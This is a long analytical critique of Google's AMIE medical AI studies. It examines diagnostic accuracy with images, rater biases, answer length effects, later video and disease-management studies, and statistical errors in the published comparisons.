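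AMIE and the physicians faced the same scenarios, which makes differences easier to detect because a paired test can use just the cases where only one of them was right. But 35 cases are still few enough that a substantial lead on ECGs or skin photographs could have gone undetected. For example, if AMIE alone had been right in 9 of the ECG cases and the physician alone in 3, AMIE would have led by 17 percentage points, but an exact paired test would have given a p-value of about 0.15. If the same pattern had held across all 105 scenarios, with 27 cases against 9, the p-value would have been about 0.004.

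The study does not show that AMIE's advantage is limited to documents, because the researchers report no test of whether its lead was larger for documents than for the other artifacts. There is also no good evidence that AMIE diagnosed the ECG and skin cases better than the physicians did. Saab and colleagues write that the top-k results "broadly mirrored" AMIE's superiority in all three specialties, but this description is generous because the ECG and skin results could be due to chance.

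The pattern matters for a study of multimodal AI because a lab report is the least visual of the three artifacts. It consists of printed words and numbers, often with the normal range next to each result. Once a model has recognised the characters, the remaining task is much like the one text-only AMIE performed. Judging the texture of a rash or the shape of an ECG wave is a different skill, and the accuracy data do not establish whether AMIE was better than a primary care physician with those artifacts.

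The document cases may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to the format. Internists invented each patient and the paperwork together, so the paperwork was likely to be consistent with the patient's case. For the ECGs and skin photographs, the researchers deliberately chose images with uncertain labels. AMIE was also far more accurate on documents than on ECGs in its simulated consultations.

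### Did the artifacts affect the diagnosis?

AMIE could in principle have won through its questions alone and gained nothing from the images. To investigate this, Saab and colleagues divided the consultations into groups according to the specialists' answers to three questions about artifacts, and compared top-3 accuracy between the groups:

| Specialists' judgement | Top-3 accuracy | AMIE compared with physicians |
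|---|---|---|
| The artifact was of low quality | Lower for both | Significantly smaller drop for AMIE |
| The doctor used the artifact appropriately in reasoning | Higher for both | Similar improvement |
| The doctor reported a finding that was not in the artifact | Lower for both | Significantly smaller drop for AMIE |

Since these analyses use top-3 accuracy, the length of the lists cannot affect them.

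Accuracy fell when the image was poor or the doctor misused it. Saab and colleagues infer that the artifacts were critical to the diagnosis, since otherwise AMIE and the physicians would have done about as well with bad images as with good ones. They also conclude that AMIE's superior accuracy came partly from the images as well as from the text of the conversation.

The groups depend on specialists' opinions of each consultation, which could be related to accuracy for reasons other than image quality. The reasoning would be strong if the researchers had assigned good and bad images at random.

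Hindsight may have influenced the specialists' ratings, since they knew the correct diagnosis. They may have been more likely to judge that a doctor used the photograph badly if they saw that the doctor's diagnosis was wrong. Accuracy would then be higher in the "appropriate use" group even if the photograph had not affected anyone's thinking.

Another possible explanation is that some cases are harder to diagnose. The quality rating was based on whether the artifact was good enough to support a clinical decision, not whether it was sharp. A clear photograph of an ambiguous rash might therefore get a low rating, and doctors would do worse on that case because the disease is difficult to recognise.

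The conclusion about AMIE's superiority needs an extra step as well. Appropriate use of the artifact went with a similar improvement for AMIE and for the physicians, so the improvement cannot by itself explain why AMIE was ahead. It could do so only if AMIE used the artifacts appropriately more often. Suppose accuracy is 80% with appropriate use and 50% without it, for both. If AMIE used the artifact well in 90% of consultations and the physicians in 70%, their overall accuracy would be:

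```
AMIE:        0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%
Physicians:  0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%
```

The specialists rated AMIE's use of artifacts more favourably, so this explanation is possible. But it relies on the same ratings, with the same risk of hindsight, and Saab and colleagues do not calculate how much of AMIE's lead it would explain.

### Two readings of AMIE's robustness

AMIE's diagnostic accuracy fell less than the physicians' when the image was poor and when AMIE or the physician had reported a finding that was not there. Saab and colleagues take the smaller drop with poor images to suggest that AMIE may cope better with the imperfect images common in remote care. They also suggest that its structured reasoning or repeated checks may help it recover from a misreading.

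But a system that relies less on the photograph and more on what the patient says would also lose little accuracy when the photograph is blurred. That would fit the text-only study, where AMIE's lead came from making better use of the patient's answers. The small drop in accuracy would still benefit patients with bad cameras, but it would be weak evidence of skill at interpreting images.

The result for false findings may also reflect how differently AMIE and the physicians described artifacts. For the man with chest pain, AMIE went through eight features of the ECG. The physician mentioned two, enlarged T waves and narrow QRS complexes (the spikes that mark the contraction of the heart's main chambers), and went straight on to suspect angina or a heart attack. If a system comments on everything, its mistakes are more likely to concern details that have no bearing on the diagnosis than those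 of a physician who mentions only what seems important.

The researchers could have used the severity ratings to examine this, since the specialists marked each false finding as clinically significant or insignificant. The preprint does not report accuracy separately for the two groups, give the number of consultations in each, or explain how the researchers combined three specialists' answers when they disagreed about a consultation's group.

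The preprint does not compare accuracy between the ECGs and documents supplied as clean images and those supplied as phone photographs of a screen. That comparison would have been a better test of image quality, especially if the researchers had chosen at random which artifacts to photograph, because the division did not depend on anyone's opinion of the consultation. With about 35 cases in each half, though, the result would have been imprecise.

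### Reading images and taking a history

The top-k results measure AMIE's combined performance in a consultation at asking questions, interpreting the artifact, and ranking the conditions. They support the claim that AMIE was more accurate than the 19 physicians at this combined task in a text chat, but they do not show that it was better at reading images.

The two skills are hard to separate in the case of the man with chest pain. AMIE and the physician read his ECG differently, but they also had different information about his pain. Either difference could explain why only AMIE ranked costochondritis first. In the other two printed cases, what the patient said pointed to the right diagnosis even without the artifact.

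The automated tests do not settle the matter either, because none of them gave AMIE the conversation without the image.

The researchers could find out with fairly little extra work by extending a method from the text-only study, in which AMIE made diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. AMIE would diagnose each of the 210 multimodal consultations twice, once from the full transcript and once with the artifact and any description of it removed. The drop in accuracy would be a direct estimate of how much AMIE gained from the artifact. If physicians who had not seen the cases did the same task, the researchers could compare their drop in accuracy with AMIE's. They could also see whether physicians made better diagnoses from transcripts in which AMIE had asked the questions.

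For now, the best evidence on AMIE's image reading is the specialists' direct ratings of how accurately it interpreted each artifact. The diagnostic accuracy results are consistent with AMIE reading images well, but they would look much the same if it were excellent at taking histories and only average at reading images.

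## Ratings of the conversations and of image handling

The specialists rated AMIE's interpretations of skin photographs, ECGs and clinical documents as more accurate than the physicians'. They also scored AMIE higher for taking a history, making a diagnosis and planning what to do next. The patient actors often found AMIE more empathetic and trustworthy. Saab and colleagues report that AMIE did significantly better on 7 of 9 measures of handling these artifacts and on 29 of 32 other measures.

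### What the two counts cover

The nine measures of artifact handling are probably the eleven MUH questions minus the two that describe the case and not the doctor. The arithmetic then works out. Hallucination is the only aspect of artifact handling for which the preprint's text reports no significant difference, and the rubric asks about it twice, once for the chat and once for the written report. Without those two questions, seven remain:

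- engagement with the artifact
- requests for more artifacts
- interpretation
- reasoning
- accuracy of answers
- how well the doctor addressed the actor's questions about the artifact
- how well the doctor explained the findings to the actor.

This is an inference, since Saab and colleagues do not list the seven in the text. The one on requests for more artifacts is based on fewer consultations than the rest, because specialists answered it only if they thought the case needed more artifacts.

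The other count, which the abstract attributes to the specialists, includes diagnostic accuracy. The text-only study also had 32 specialist axes, so the new count probably covers much the same questions. Most of the actors' ratings would then be separate from the 29.

Saab and colleagues do not discuss the three measures on which AMIE had no significant lead. These cannot include the questions that the actors answered from the General Medical Council and PACES questionnaires, because AMIE led significantly on all of them. They also cannot include the appropriateness of diagnoses and management plans, which the specialists rated significantly higher for AMIE in all three specialties. In the text-only study, the two measures on which the specialists did not rate AMIE significantly higher were made-up facts and the advice to move to a video or in-person visit. AMIE may have led on the second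 in the new study, because Saab and Freyberg list appropriate escalation among the areas where the specialists scored it higher.

Luck cannot explain AMIE's lead on 29 of 32 measures. If AMIE and the physicians had been equally good, 32 tests at the usual 5% level would have produced between one and two false positives on average. But the measures are not independent, because a specialist who finds one doctor careful and the other hurried will probably carry that impression through the whole questionnaire. If one general impression lay behind most of the ratings, asking 60 similar questions about the same consultations would have put AMIE ahead on about 54 of them without adding any evidence.

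The counts also hide how large each lead was. A small, consistent advantage and a huge one both add one to the total.

### From three specialists to one preference

For each scenario, a majority vote turned the preferences of three specialists into one. These invented scores show how the vote works:

| Scenario | Specialist A | Specialist B | Specialist C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMIE 4, PCP 3 | AMIE 5, PCP 4 | AMIE 2, PCP 4 | AMIE |
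| 2 | AMIE 5, PCP 2 | AMIE 4, PCP 4 | AMIE 3, PCP 3 | Tie |
| 3 | AMIE 4, PCP 3 | AMIE 3, PCP 3 | AMIE 3, PCP 4 | Tie |

In scenario 1, AMIE won by two votes to one, although the dissenting specialist had the strongest opinion and the two doctors had the same total score. In scenario 2, one specialist strongly favoured AMIE, but the other two judged it a tie, so the majority verdict was a tie. In scenario 3, each specialist reached a different verdict.

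A majority vote limits the influence of one eccentric rater. It also tends to magnify whichever lead exists. Suppose each specialist prefers AMIE with a probability of 60%, the physician with 20%, and neither with 20%, and that the three decide independently. Then:

```
P(AMIE wins)      = 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ ≈ 65%
P(physician wins) = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%
P(tie)            ≈ 25%
```

When individual specialists prefer AMIE three times as often as the physician, a majority vote among independent raters would favor AMIE six times as often. The real effect of voting must be smaller, because specialists who read the same two transcripts will agree more often than independent raters would. A chart of majority votes still makes AMIE look further ahead than the individual specialists' preferences would. The actors' preferences were not combined by vote. Each is one person's opinion, because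 the same actor played both consultations in a scenario.

### The specialists' ratings

In dermatology, cardiology and internal medicine, the specialists rated AMIE's differential diagnoses and management plans more appropriate than the physicians' (p < 0.001 for each). Saab and Freyberg add that AMIE's differentials were more complete.

The specialists' ratings of the differentials favored AMIE more clearly than the accuracy results did. AMIE's lead in top-k accuracy was significant only for the document cases, but the specialists also clearly preferred its lists for ECGs and skin photographs. A rating on a scale can reflect differences that right-or-wrong scoring leaves out. For example, a specialist can give credit for sensible alternatives further down the list, or mark down a doctor who found the right disease but added two implausible ones.

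The specialists may also have rewarded long lists. They rated how comprehensive each differential was, and a list of ten conditions has an obvious advantage over a list of three. The preprint does not separate these explanations, though it could have done so by comparing ratings only for cases in which AMIE and the physician both ranked the correct condition first.

The specialists rated AMIE's interpretation of the artifacts as more accurate than the primary care physicians' in all three specialties (p < 0.001), and more often judged that it had used them appropriately in its reasoning (p < 0.05). These are the study's most direct results on image reading, and they favour AMIE even for ECGs, the artifact on which its base model was weakest in the automated tests.

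However, the interpretation scale penalizes both reporting an important finding wrongly and leaving it out. The specialists based this rating on the artifact and the written report, in which AMIE and the physicians both had to describe their findings. A physician who noticed an important feature but did not write it down would therefore score the same as one who never noticed it.

A physician filling in a form after a long typed chat has several reasons to keep it short that don't apply to AMIE, which generates its report in one go. The ratings are good evidence that AMIE reported the contents of artifacts more fully and accurately, but weaker evidence that it detected more in them. Better reporting is still valuable in itself, because the next doctor has only the report to go on. Separate scores for errors and omissions would have shown how much of the gap came from each.

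### The patient actors' ratings

The actors rated AMIE higher than the physicians for politeness, listening, explaining the condition, involving the patient in decisions, honesty, building rapport, showing empathy and dealing with the patient's concerns. All of these differences were significant (p < 0.01). In each of the three specialties, the actors were happier to return to AMIE than to the physician (p < 0.001).

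They also rated how well the doctor had addressed what they wanted to know about the artifacts and how clearly the doctor had explained the findings. AMIE did better on both (p < 0.01).

An actor can judge whether a reply is kind, clear or dismissive, and 105 such judgements are useful. But an actor who reads that a mole might be cancer is not frightened, and has no earlier experience with the doctor. Trust is especially hard to act because real patients base it partly on whether a doctor's advice turns out well, and the actors, who never took the medicine, could not learn this.

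The medium also matters more for these ratings than for the others. A doctor in a clinic can show concern by looking up from the screen or leaving a silence, but in a text chat they have to type it. AMIE did so in nearly every message, while the physicians mostly went straight to the next question. Saab and colleagues think that video calls may foster stronger rapport and trust. The actors' ratings therefore show that AMIE was better at expressing empathy in writing. The study could not determine whether patients would feel the same difference in person.

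### Findings that were not there

Both AMIE and the physicians sometimes hallucinated, reporting something that was not in the artifact. Saab and colleagues found no significant difference in hallucinations between them in any of the three specialties (p > 0.05), and Saab and Freyberg describe the two as "statistically indistinguishable".

According to a news report on the *Nature Medicine* version, however, AMIE misreported findings less often than the physicians did. The journal version may contain a new analysis, or the news report may have treated a non-significant difference as a real one. Neither the preprint nor Google's announcement shows which explanation is correct. All three accounts are consistent with the study not finding that AMIE misreported artifacts more often than the physicians.

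Even that statement leaves room for a sizeable difference. The preprint's text gives no hallucination rates, but suppose specialists had found false findings in 10% of AMIE's consultations and 10% of the physicians'. Treating the consultations as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be:

```
all 105 scenarios:           1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 105) ≈ 8 points
35 scenarios per specialty:  1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 35)  ≈ 14 points
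```

The study could easily have missed a true difference of several percentage points between AMIE's hallucination rate and the physicians', in either direction, particularly within one specialty. The preprint's phrase "no increase in hallucination" is therefore too strong if it means that the researchers ruled out an increase.

Counting the consultations with a false finding also doesn't account for how many comments were made in each. In the chest pain case, AMIE commented on eight features of the ECG and the physician commented on two. Suppose these numbers were typical, and AMIE and the physician each included a false finding in 10% of consultations. If errors were independent and equally likely in each of a reader's comments, AMIE would have been wrong in about 1.3% of its comments and the physician in about 5.1%, which would make AMIE much more reliable per comment.

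For the patient, though, the rate per consultation matters more, because a single false finding can misdirect the whole consultation. A system that describes everything it sees has more chances to report a false finding, but its descriptions also give the patient, or a doctor reading the transcript later, more chances to catch the error. Neither of them can check a physician's reading of an ECG if the physician does not describe it.

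Splitting the counts by the specialists' severity ratings would show how often AMIE and the physicians made mistakes that might harm someone.

### Two consultations about the same bumps

The woman with bumps on her forearm makes a good test of what the ratings reward, because AMIE and the physician agreed on the diagnosis, molluscum contagiosum. Neither list included the two alternatives in the scenario, a viral rash and the Koebner phenomenon. The consultations differed in almost every other way:

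| | AMIE | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the doctor's messages | More than 1,500 words | About 260 words |
| Comments on the photograph | Described the colour, the central dents and the linear arrangement, twice | None |
| How to confirm the diagnosis | Skin scraping or biopsy | A closer look in person |
| Treatments mentioned | Creams, freezing, scraping the bumps off | Topical treatments, freezing, laser |
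| Advice about spread | Ask her partner to check their skin | Avoid scratching and then touching another part of the body, cover the bumps around other people, wash hands often |

AMIE took the more thorough history. It asked about medicines, allergies, family history, pets and time outdoors, none of which the physician asked about specifically. When the photograph arrived, AMIE described its visible features and connected them with the dent the patient had already mentioned. It later explained what molluscum is, how people catch it and how a biopsy works, and gave advice on finding a dermatologist.

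AMIE was less good at answering the patient's questions when she asked them. She asked whether anything in the photos looked concerning. AMIE called this a great question, described the bumps again and promised to share some thoughts later. She then said she was worried that the bumps might be contagious and spread to her body or her partner. AMIE replied that this was an understandable concern and that it would keep it in mind. It didn't tell her until the following message that the likely diagnosis was contagious but usually not serious.

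AMIE never told her how to keep the bumps from spreading to other parts of her body, which was half of what she had asked. It mentioned towels and public pools only as ways she might have caught the virus. When she said she would not go back to the pool, AMIE said this was understandable and moved on to the biopsy.

The physician's advice was short and easy to follow. One message covered whether the condition was contagious, whether it was harmful and how she might have got it. In the next, the physician said that the bumps go away with time, that treatments exist, and that a doctor who saw them in person should be able to diagnose them. When she asked whether there was anything else she should know, the physician told her how to avoid spreading them.

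But the physician never commented on the photograph. When they eventually suggested molluscum, they said they were going by her description and would like a better look, so she could reasonably have concluded that the photo was useless.

Which consultation was better depends on what the patient needed. AMIE helped her understand the condition better and reassured her more, and at the end she thanked it for easing her concerns. The physician gave her something to do that evening. For the next step, the physician thought a visual examination would be enough, but AMIE suggested taking a skin sample, even though it had told her that molluscum is benign and usually clears up without treatment.

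The study's questionnaires would capture some of these differences much more easily than others. AMIE's description of the photograph counts directly towards the ratings for engagement and for how clearly the doctor explained the findings. Its thanks and reassurance could raise separate scores for politeness, listening, empathy, rapport and the handling of concerns. But the physician's advice about scratching and handwashing and the choice between a biopsy and a closer look are both parts of a management plan, so a specialist who strongly preferred the physician on both points could express this in only a few ratings.

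The preprint does not give the scores for this pair, so it doesn't show whether the specialists or the actor preferred AMIE. But the example shows how a doctor could score higher on most axes while giving less useful advice on the point that worried the patient most. A few questionnaire items specific to each case, such as whether the doctor told her how to avoid spreading the infection, would have made the overall result more informative. Ordinary OSCEs use checklists of such items.

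### Do longer answers get better ratings?

AMIE wrote about six times as much as the physician in the molluscum case, and its messages were also much longer in the text-only study. If people rate longer medical answers more highly regardless of content, part of AMIE's lead comes from the length of its answers.

AI judges seem to favour length. Ansari and colleagues measured this in language models that ranked each other's answers to physicians' questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. In the models' conversations with simulated patients, the improvement was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. These comparisons controlled for which model wrote the answer, so the effect was not simply due to better models writing more.

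Longer answers may deserve higher scores because they usually contain more. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to the same clinical questions. The median answer from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 500 characters to about 1,900. Both models' scores rose with length, but the researchers warn that the instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their length.

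These results may not apply to the AMIE study, where people gave the ratings. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), on counselling people with diabetes, provides more comparable evidence. Three blinded raters, presumably human, scored each answer. The length of an answer had no significant association with its ratings for overall quality, clinical accuracy, guideline adherence, actionability or personalisation. For each extra 100 words, overall quality ratings were about 0.07 points higher for the chatbot's answers and 0.06 points lower for the clinicians'.

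This is evidence against a strong general preference for long answers, but it does not rule out an effect of length on the AMIE ratings. For the chatbot, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 0.21 for every additional 100 words. A gain of 0.21 would matter a good deal if it held across the gap of more than 1,200 words in the molluscum case. Tu and colleagues had suspected that length affected empathy scores in particular, and such an effect might not appear in ratings of overall quality or clinical accuracy.

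Doctors seem to find AI answers too long. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who revised AI-generated answers to patients' questions typically shortened them, from an average of 356 characters to 264. Other doctors then rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and harm. They rated edited answers "harmful" 7 times and answers that the doctors had written themselves 14 times. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that the cuts made the answers dangerous.

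Saab and colleagues instead think the actors preferred AMIE because patients valued having it put its visual findings into words. On this view, the extra words are part of good care and should raise the rating.

The molluscum case partly supports this. AMIE's description of the photograph was useful to the patient, and the physician should have provided one. The description took only three sentences, or about 35 words, so a physician could have matched it by adding a single line to the chat. Most of AMIE's other text was thanks, repetition of what the patient had just said, announcements that it would be back shortly, and a long account of a procedure it could not arrange. Saab and colleagues' argument justifies the description but little of this other text.

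The researchers could test the two explanations by editing the transcripts they already have. They would make two versions of each AMIE consultation. The first would keep every medical fact, question and description of an artifact but cut the rest, so that its length was closer to that of the physicians' consultations. The second would keep the original length and remove only the descriptions of the artifact. New raters would then compare both with the original. If the short version scored as well as the original and the version without descriptions scored worse, Saab and colleagues would be right about what the actors valued. If the short version lost much of AMIE's lead in empathy and trust, the length of AMIE's messages would explain a good deal of its ratings.

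## Later simulated studies: live video and repeat visits

In the multimodal study, physicians had to type, and each patient came only once. Google's researchers have since published simulated studies that each lift one of these restrictions. In the latest, from August 2026, Nagda and colleagues compared AMIE (Video), a version of AMIE that speaks, listens and watches the patient through a camera, with physicians who saw patients by video call.

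### Three agents working in parallel

Spoken conversation leaves little time for reasoning. In a text chat, AMIE can take a while to revise its differential, but a caller who hears nothing for 20 seconds may think the line has gone dead. AMIE (Video) therefore divides the work among three agents, separately prompted Gemini models that run at the same time:

- The Talker holds the conversation. It replies once the patient has been silent for long enough, and stops if the patient interrupts. To answer quickly, it does little reasoning and uses only the last five seconds of video.
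- The Planner keeps a summary of the case, a differential diagnosis, a management plan and a list of goals, such as finding out when the pain began or asking the patient to move a shoulder. It revises these at most once every ten seconds.
- The Perception agent analyses a longer stretch of sound and video and keeps a list of medically relevant signs. If the patient coughs at the start of the call, the cough stays on the list.

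The Talker uses the latest output from the other two agents but does not wait for them, so its information can be slightly out of date. In simulated consultations, it replied in 2.6 seconds on average, compared with 21.4 seconds for an earlier Google system whose agents ran one after another.

Nagda and colleagues used 500 short tests built around audio or video clips to measure what each agent contributed. Team members acted out 217 of them, and the rest came from public videos of real patients. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. The Talker alone scored 42%, adding the Perception agent raised the score to 58%, and all three agents together scored 59%. The Planner mattered more in whole simulated consultations, where the full system scored 87% and the Talker alone scored 71%.

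The short tests also showed serious weaknesses. The system scored 3% on nystagmus (involuntary eye movements), 24% on tremor, and 29% on judging a patient's mood and expression.

### Physicians on a video call

Fifteen professional actors played each of 100 scenarios three times, once with AMIE by video, once with AMIE by text chat, and once with a physician by video, for a total of 300 consultations. Of the 30 primary care physicians mentioned in the abstract, ten saw patients and the other 20 rated the consultations.

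Using primary care physicians as raters answers the objection that specialists may judge generalists by the wrong standard. However, each scenario had one rater for all three consultations, whereas the multimodal study had three specialists per scenario.

Unlike those in the multimodal study, the raters also had a 20-point checklist written for each case. In one scenario, a woman has gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, after taking ibuprofen almost daily for two weeks. A doctor earns points for asking about her medicines, observing that she points to her upper abdomen, and telling her to stop or cut down on the ibuprofen.

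| Share of checklist points | AMIE (Video) | AMIE (Text) | Physicians (video) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| History-taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment and management | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication and education | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Overall | 83% | 75% | 68% |

Palepu and Schaekermann cautiously describe AMIE (Video) as on par with the physicians on core skills and ahead of them on eliciting physical signs and guiding patients through examinations. On the checklists, however, AMIE's lead was significant in every row.

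The lead was largest in examination. On a general scale of how well the doctor worked with the patient to perform it, AMIE (Video) scored 72% and the physicians 39%. The physicians often relied on questions instead of asking patients to press on a sore spot or move a joint. Nagda and colleagues suggest that this was a habit from the clinic, where doctors do the examining themselves. AMIE examined more but still made mistakes. In one consultation, it did not detect that the patient was moving the wrong knee.

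The extra examination made little difference to the diagnosis. AMIE ranked the correct condition first in 91% of cases by video and 90% by text. The scenarios may have been too easy to show a benefit, and Nagda and colleagues cite older research in which the history alone was enough to diagnose most outpatients. They say more research is needed on whether the manoeuvres are worth the patient's time and effort. AMIE's lead on this part of the checklist is therefore stronger evidence that it was thorough than that it improved care.

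The patient actors saw much less difference between AMIE and the physicians than in the multimodal study, where actors rated AMIE significantly higher on everything from politeness to empathy. This time, they rated AMIE (Video) significantly higher only on assessing the patient's condition and explaining it. The physicians scored slightly higher on building a partnership and on showing interest in the patient as a person, though these differences could be due to chance.

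AMIE (Video) scored 81% for rapport and the physicians scored 82%, and the difference in empathy was not significant. Palepu and Schaekermann's announcement is therefore too positive when it says that the actors rated AMIE favourably on empathy and rapport compared with the physicians. The physicians also had to keep their cameras off, because AMIE has no face to show. They might have built more rapport if patients could have seen them nod or smile.

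### Did leaving text chat help the physicians?

Nagda and colleagues think that the text-chat studies may have underestimated physicians, who are more used to consulting by phone or video. The actors' ratings fit this explanation, but a comparison with the multimodal study cannot confirm it, because too much else changed:

| | Multimodal study | Video study |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE's base model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
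| Cases | Skin photographs, ECGs and documents | Conditions an actor can portray, with no skin cases |
| Physicians | 19, in India and Canada | 10, certified in the US |
| Raters | Specialists | Primary care physicians |

AMIE's lead should grow with a stronger model and shrink when physicians can speak. If both effects occurred, comparing the two studies would not show how large either one was.

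Nagda and colleagues' pilot study is more informative. Actors played 20 other scenarios six times each, with AMIE and with physicians, by text, by audio and by video. Gemini 3 Flash then scored the consultations on the case checklists:

| Overall checklist score | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AMIE | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
| Physicians | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| AMIE's lead, in points | 16.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 |

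Speaking instead of typing raised the physicians' overall score by 11 points and AMIE's by about one. The physicians' history-taking score rose from 57.5% to 77.5%, almost level with AMIE's 78.3%. Adding video then raised AMIE's overall score by 6 points and the physicians' by 2. With video, both gained 17 or 18 points on perception and examination, but the physicians' scores for history-taking and clinical reasoning fell by 4 or 5 points while AMIE's rose.

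With only 20 scenarios, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' video score runs from 58% to 79%. A different physician also handled each of the three formats for a given scenario, so differences in skill could explain some of the change. And people can say more in a few minutes than they can type, which could raise the scores of spoken consultations if the AI judge tends to rate longer answers higher.

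Even so, this is the best available evidence that typing held the physicians back. It suggests that AMIE would still have led in the multimodal study if the physicians could have talked, but by a smaller margin. It does not apply to reading skin photographs, ECGs or lab reports, because the video scenarios were not built around them.

The video study also shares several of the multimodal study's limits. The patients were actors, and AMIE's synthetic voice was easy to tell from a human one. The voice could have put AMIE at a disadvantage. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot.

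Even fewer physicians took part than before. Each conducted about ten consultations, and the analysis matched results by scenario but did not adjust for differences between physicians. If scores from the same physician had a correlation of 0.1, the 100 consultations would provide as much information about physicians in general as roughly 53 independent consultations.

### AI co-clinician

Three months earlier, physicians had clearly outperformed another Google system in a video study. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested AI co-clinician, which has only two agents. A Talker speaks with the patient and also interprets the video and audio, while a Clinical Planner tracks the case and directs the Talker to questions or examinations it has missed.

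Ten internal medicine residents acted out 20 scenarios, and half of them were acted out twice, by different residents. Each time, the resident consulted AI co-clinician, the same system without its Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime voice model and one of three physicians, making 120 consultations in all. The residents also scored the consultations. They knew when they were talking to a physician, but not which AI system they were using.

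The physicians earned 85% of the points on the case-specific checklists, AI co-clinician 69%, GPT-Realtime 35% and the version without a Planner 25%. AI co-clinician matched the physicians on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where, with 92% for both. It was well behind on most other skills:

- physical examination, 51% against 73%
- detecting red flags, the warning signs of a dangerous condition, 67% against 87%
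- treatment steps, 69% against 88%.

Shah and colleagues call the system "non-inferior" in communication and counselling, where it scored 75% and the physicians scored 92%. They give no non-inferiority margin, and a 17-point gap is a poor basis for the claim. They seem to mean only that the difference was not statistically significant.

The system conducted some impressive examinations. It had a patient with asthma demonstrate an inhaler, spotted three errors and coached the patient through a better technique. It guided another patient through an arm test, which revealed that a shoulder injury was causing what the patient had called upper back pain. But it also told a patient to "follow my finger", although it has no fingers. When an actor playing a patient with pancreatitis pointed to the navel, the system took this to mean the upper abdomen.

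The system also missed steps that matter in particular diseases. It did not properly ask a patient with depression about self-harm. It sent patients with unstable angina, a warning sign of a heart attack, to the emergency department but did not name the tests they needed, such as an ECG.

The system sometimes reported examination findings that fitted the likely diagnosis but that nobody had observed, a failure Shah and colleagues call contextual completion. For example, it gave specific findings from listening to the body, although it had no stethoscope. Such hallucinations are especially risky because the invented finding agrees with the rest of the case and so looks like confirmation.

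AI co-clinician came fairly close to the physicians on general ratings of its diagnoses and management plans, but case-specific checklists showed that it missed red flags and essential treatment steps more often than they did. The multimodal study relied on general questionnaires and had no such checklists, so it could have missed similar omissions.

The general ratings were also less consistent. For the ten scenarios that two residents acted out, Shah and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b to compare how each resident ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime. Tau-b is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.92 for the total checklist score but only 0.44 for empathy and −0.06 for how well the doctor addressed the patient's concerns. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the consultations, since the residents rated separate ones.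 Still, the multimodal study's ratings of these two qualities came from one actor per scenario, so individual taste may have influenced them considerably.

Physicians won this comparison but lost the one with AMIE (Video) partly because the AI had improved, with newer Gemini models and an extra agent. The physicians also differed. The three in the earlier study worked at academic medical centres in Boston and Stanford and knew that researchers were comparing them with AI. They scored 73% on physical examination, while the ten in the later study scored 47% on perception and examination. The cases and checklists differed, so these scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that AMIE (Video)'s large lead in examination depends on which physicians it faced. The earlier study's residents also had medical training, which made them unusually good at following examination instructions.

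### Managing a disease over three visits

After diagnosing a patient, doctors often have to choose a treatment, see whether it works and change it if it doesn't. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE on this task in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, June 2026).

This version of AMIE had two agents. One chatted with the patient by text, and the other spent up to a minute working on the management plan. The second agent searched a library of 627 UK clinical guidelines, usually selected about six, wrote four draft plans and merged them into one that cited the guidelines. Both agents ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model than the one used in the multimodal study. The developers had also trained the chat agent further on medical data.

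Actors played 100 scenarios, each with three visits, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians in Canada and India. New symptoms, test results and responses to treatment appeared at each visit. The physicians could search the same guidelines, take notes and reread earlier conversations. Three specialists then rated every visit. The table shows how often their typical rating was favourable, with AMIE's figure first:

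| Specialists' judgement | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% vs 72% | 96% vs 80% | 98% vs 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% vs 66% | 90% vs 62% | 94% vs 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% vs 62% | 95% vs 65% | 95% vs 67% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91% vs 87% | 93% vs 75% | 97% vs 79% |
| Tests in line with guidelines | 91% vs 77% | 94% vs 76% | 93% vs 82% |

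Liévin and colleagues conclude that AMIE's management reasoning was non-inferior to the physicians' overall, and that its plans were more precise and followed guidelines more closely. A precise plan specifies, for example, which antibiotic to prescribe, at what dose and for how long, rather than just that an antibiotic is needed. The physicians did not score significantly higher on any measure.

At least two of the published comparisons cannot be right as printed. At the second visit, AMIE's follow-up advice was appropriate in 100% of scenarios and the physicians' in 97%, with a reported p-value below 0.001. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the scenarios where one doctor got a favourable rating and the other did not. Here there were three, all in AMIE's favour, so the exact two-sided p-value is:

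```
2 × 0.5³ = 0.25
```

The p-value of 0.014 for the guideline comparison (91% versus 87%) is also too small for a four-point difference in 100 scenarios. According to this study's *Peer Review File*, a referee had questioned a result in the submitted manuscript that was similar to the first one. These errors do not undermine the main findings, because the gaps in overall appropriateness and precision are much larger.

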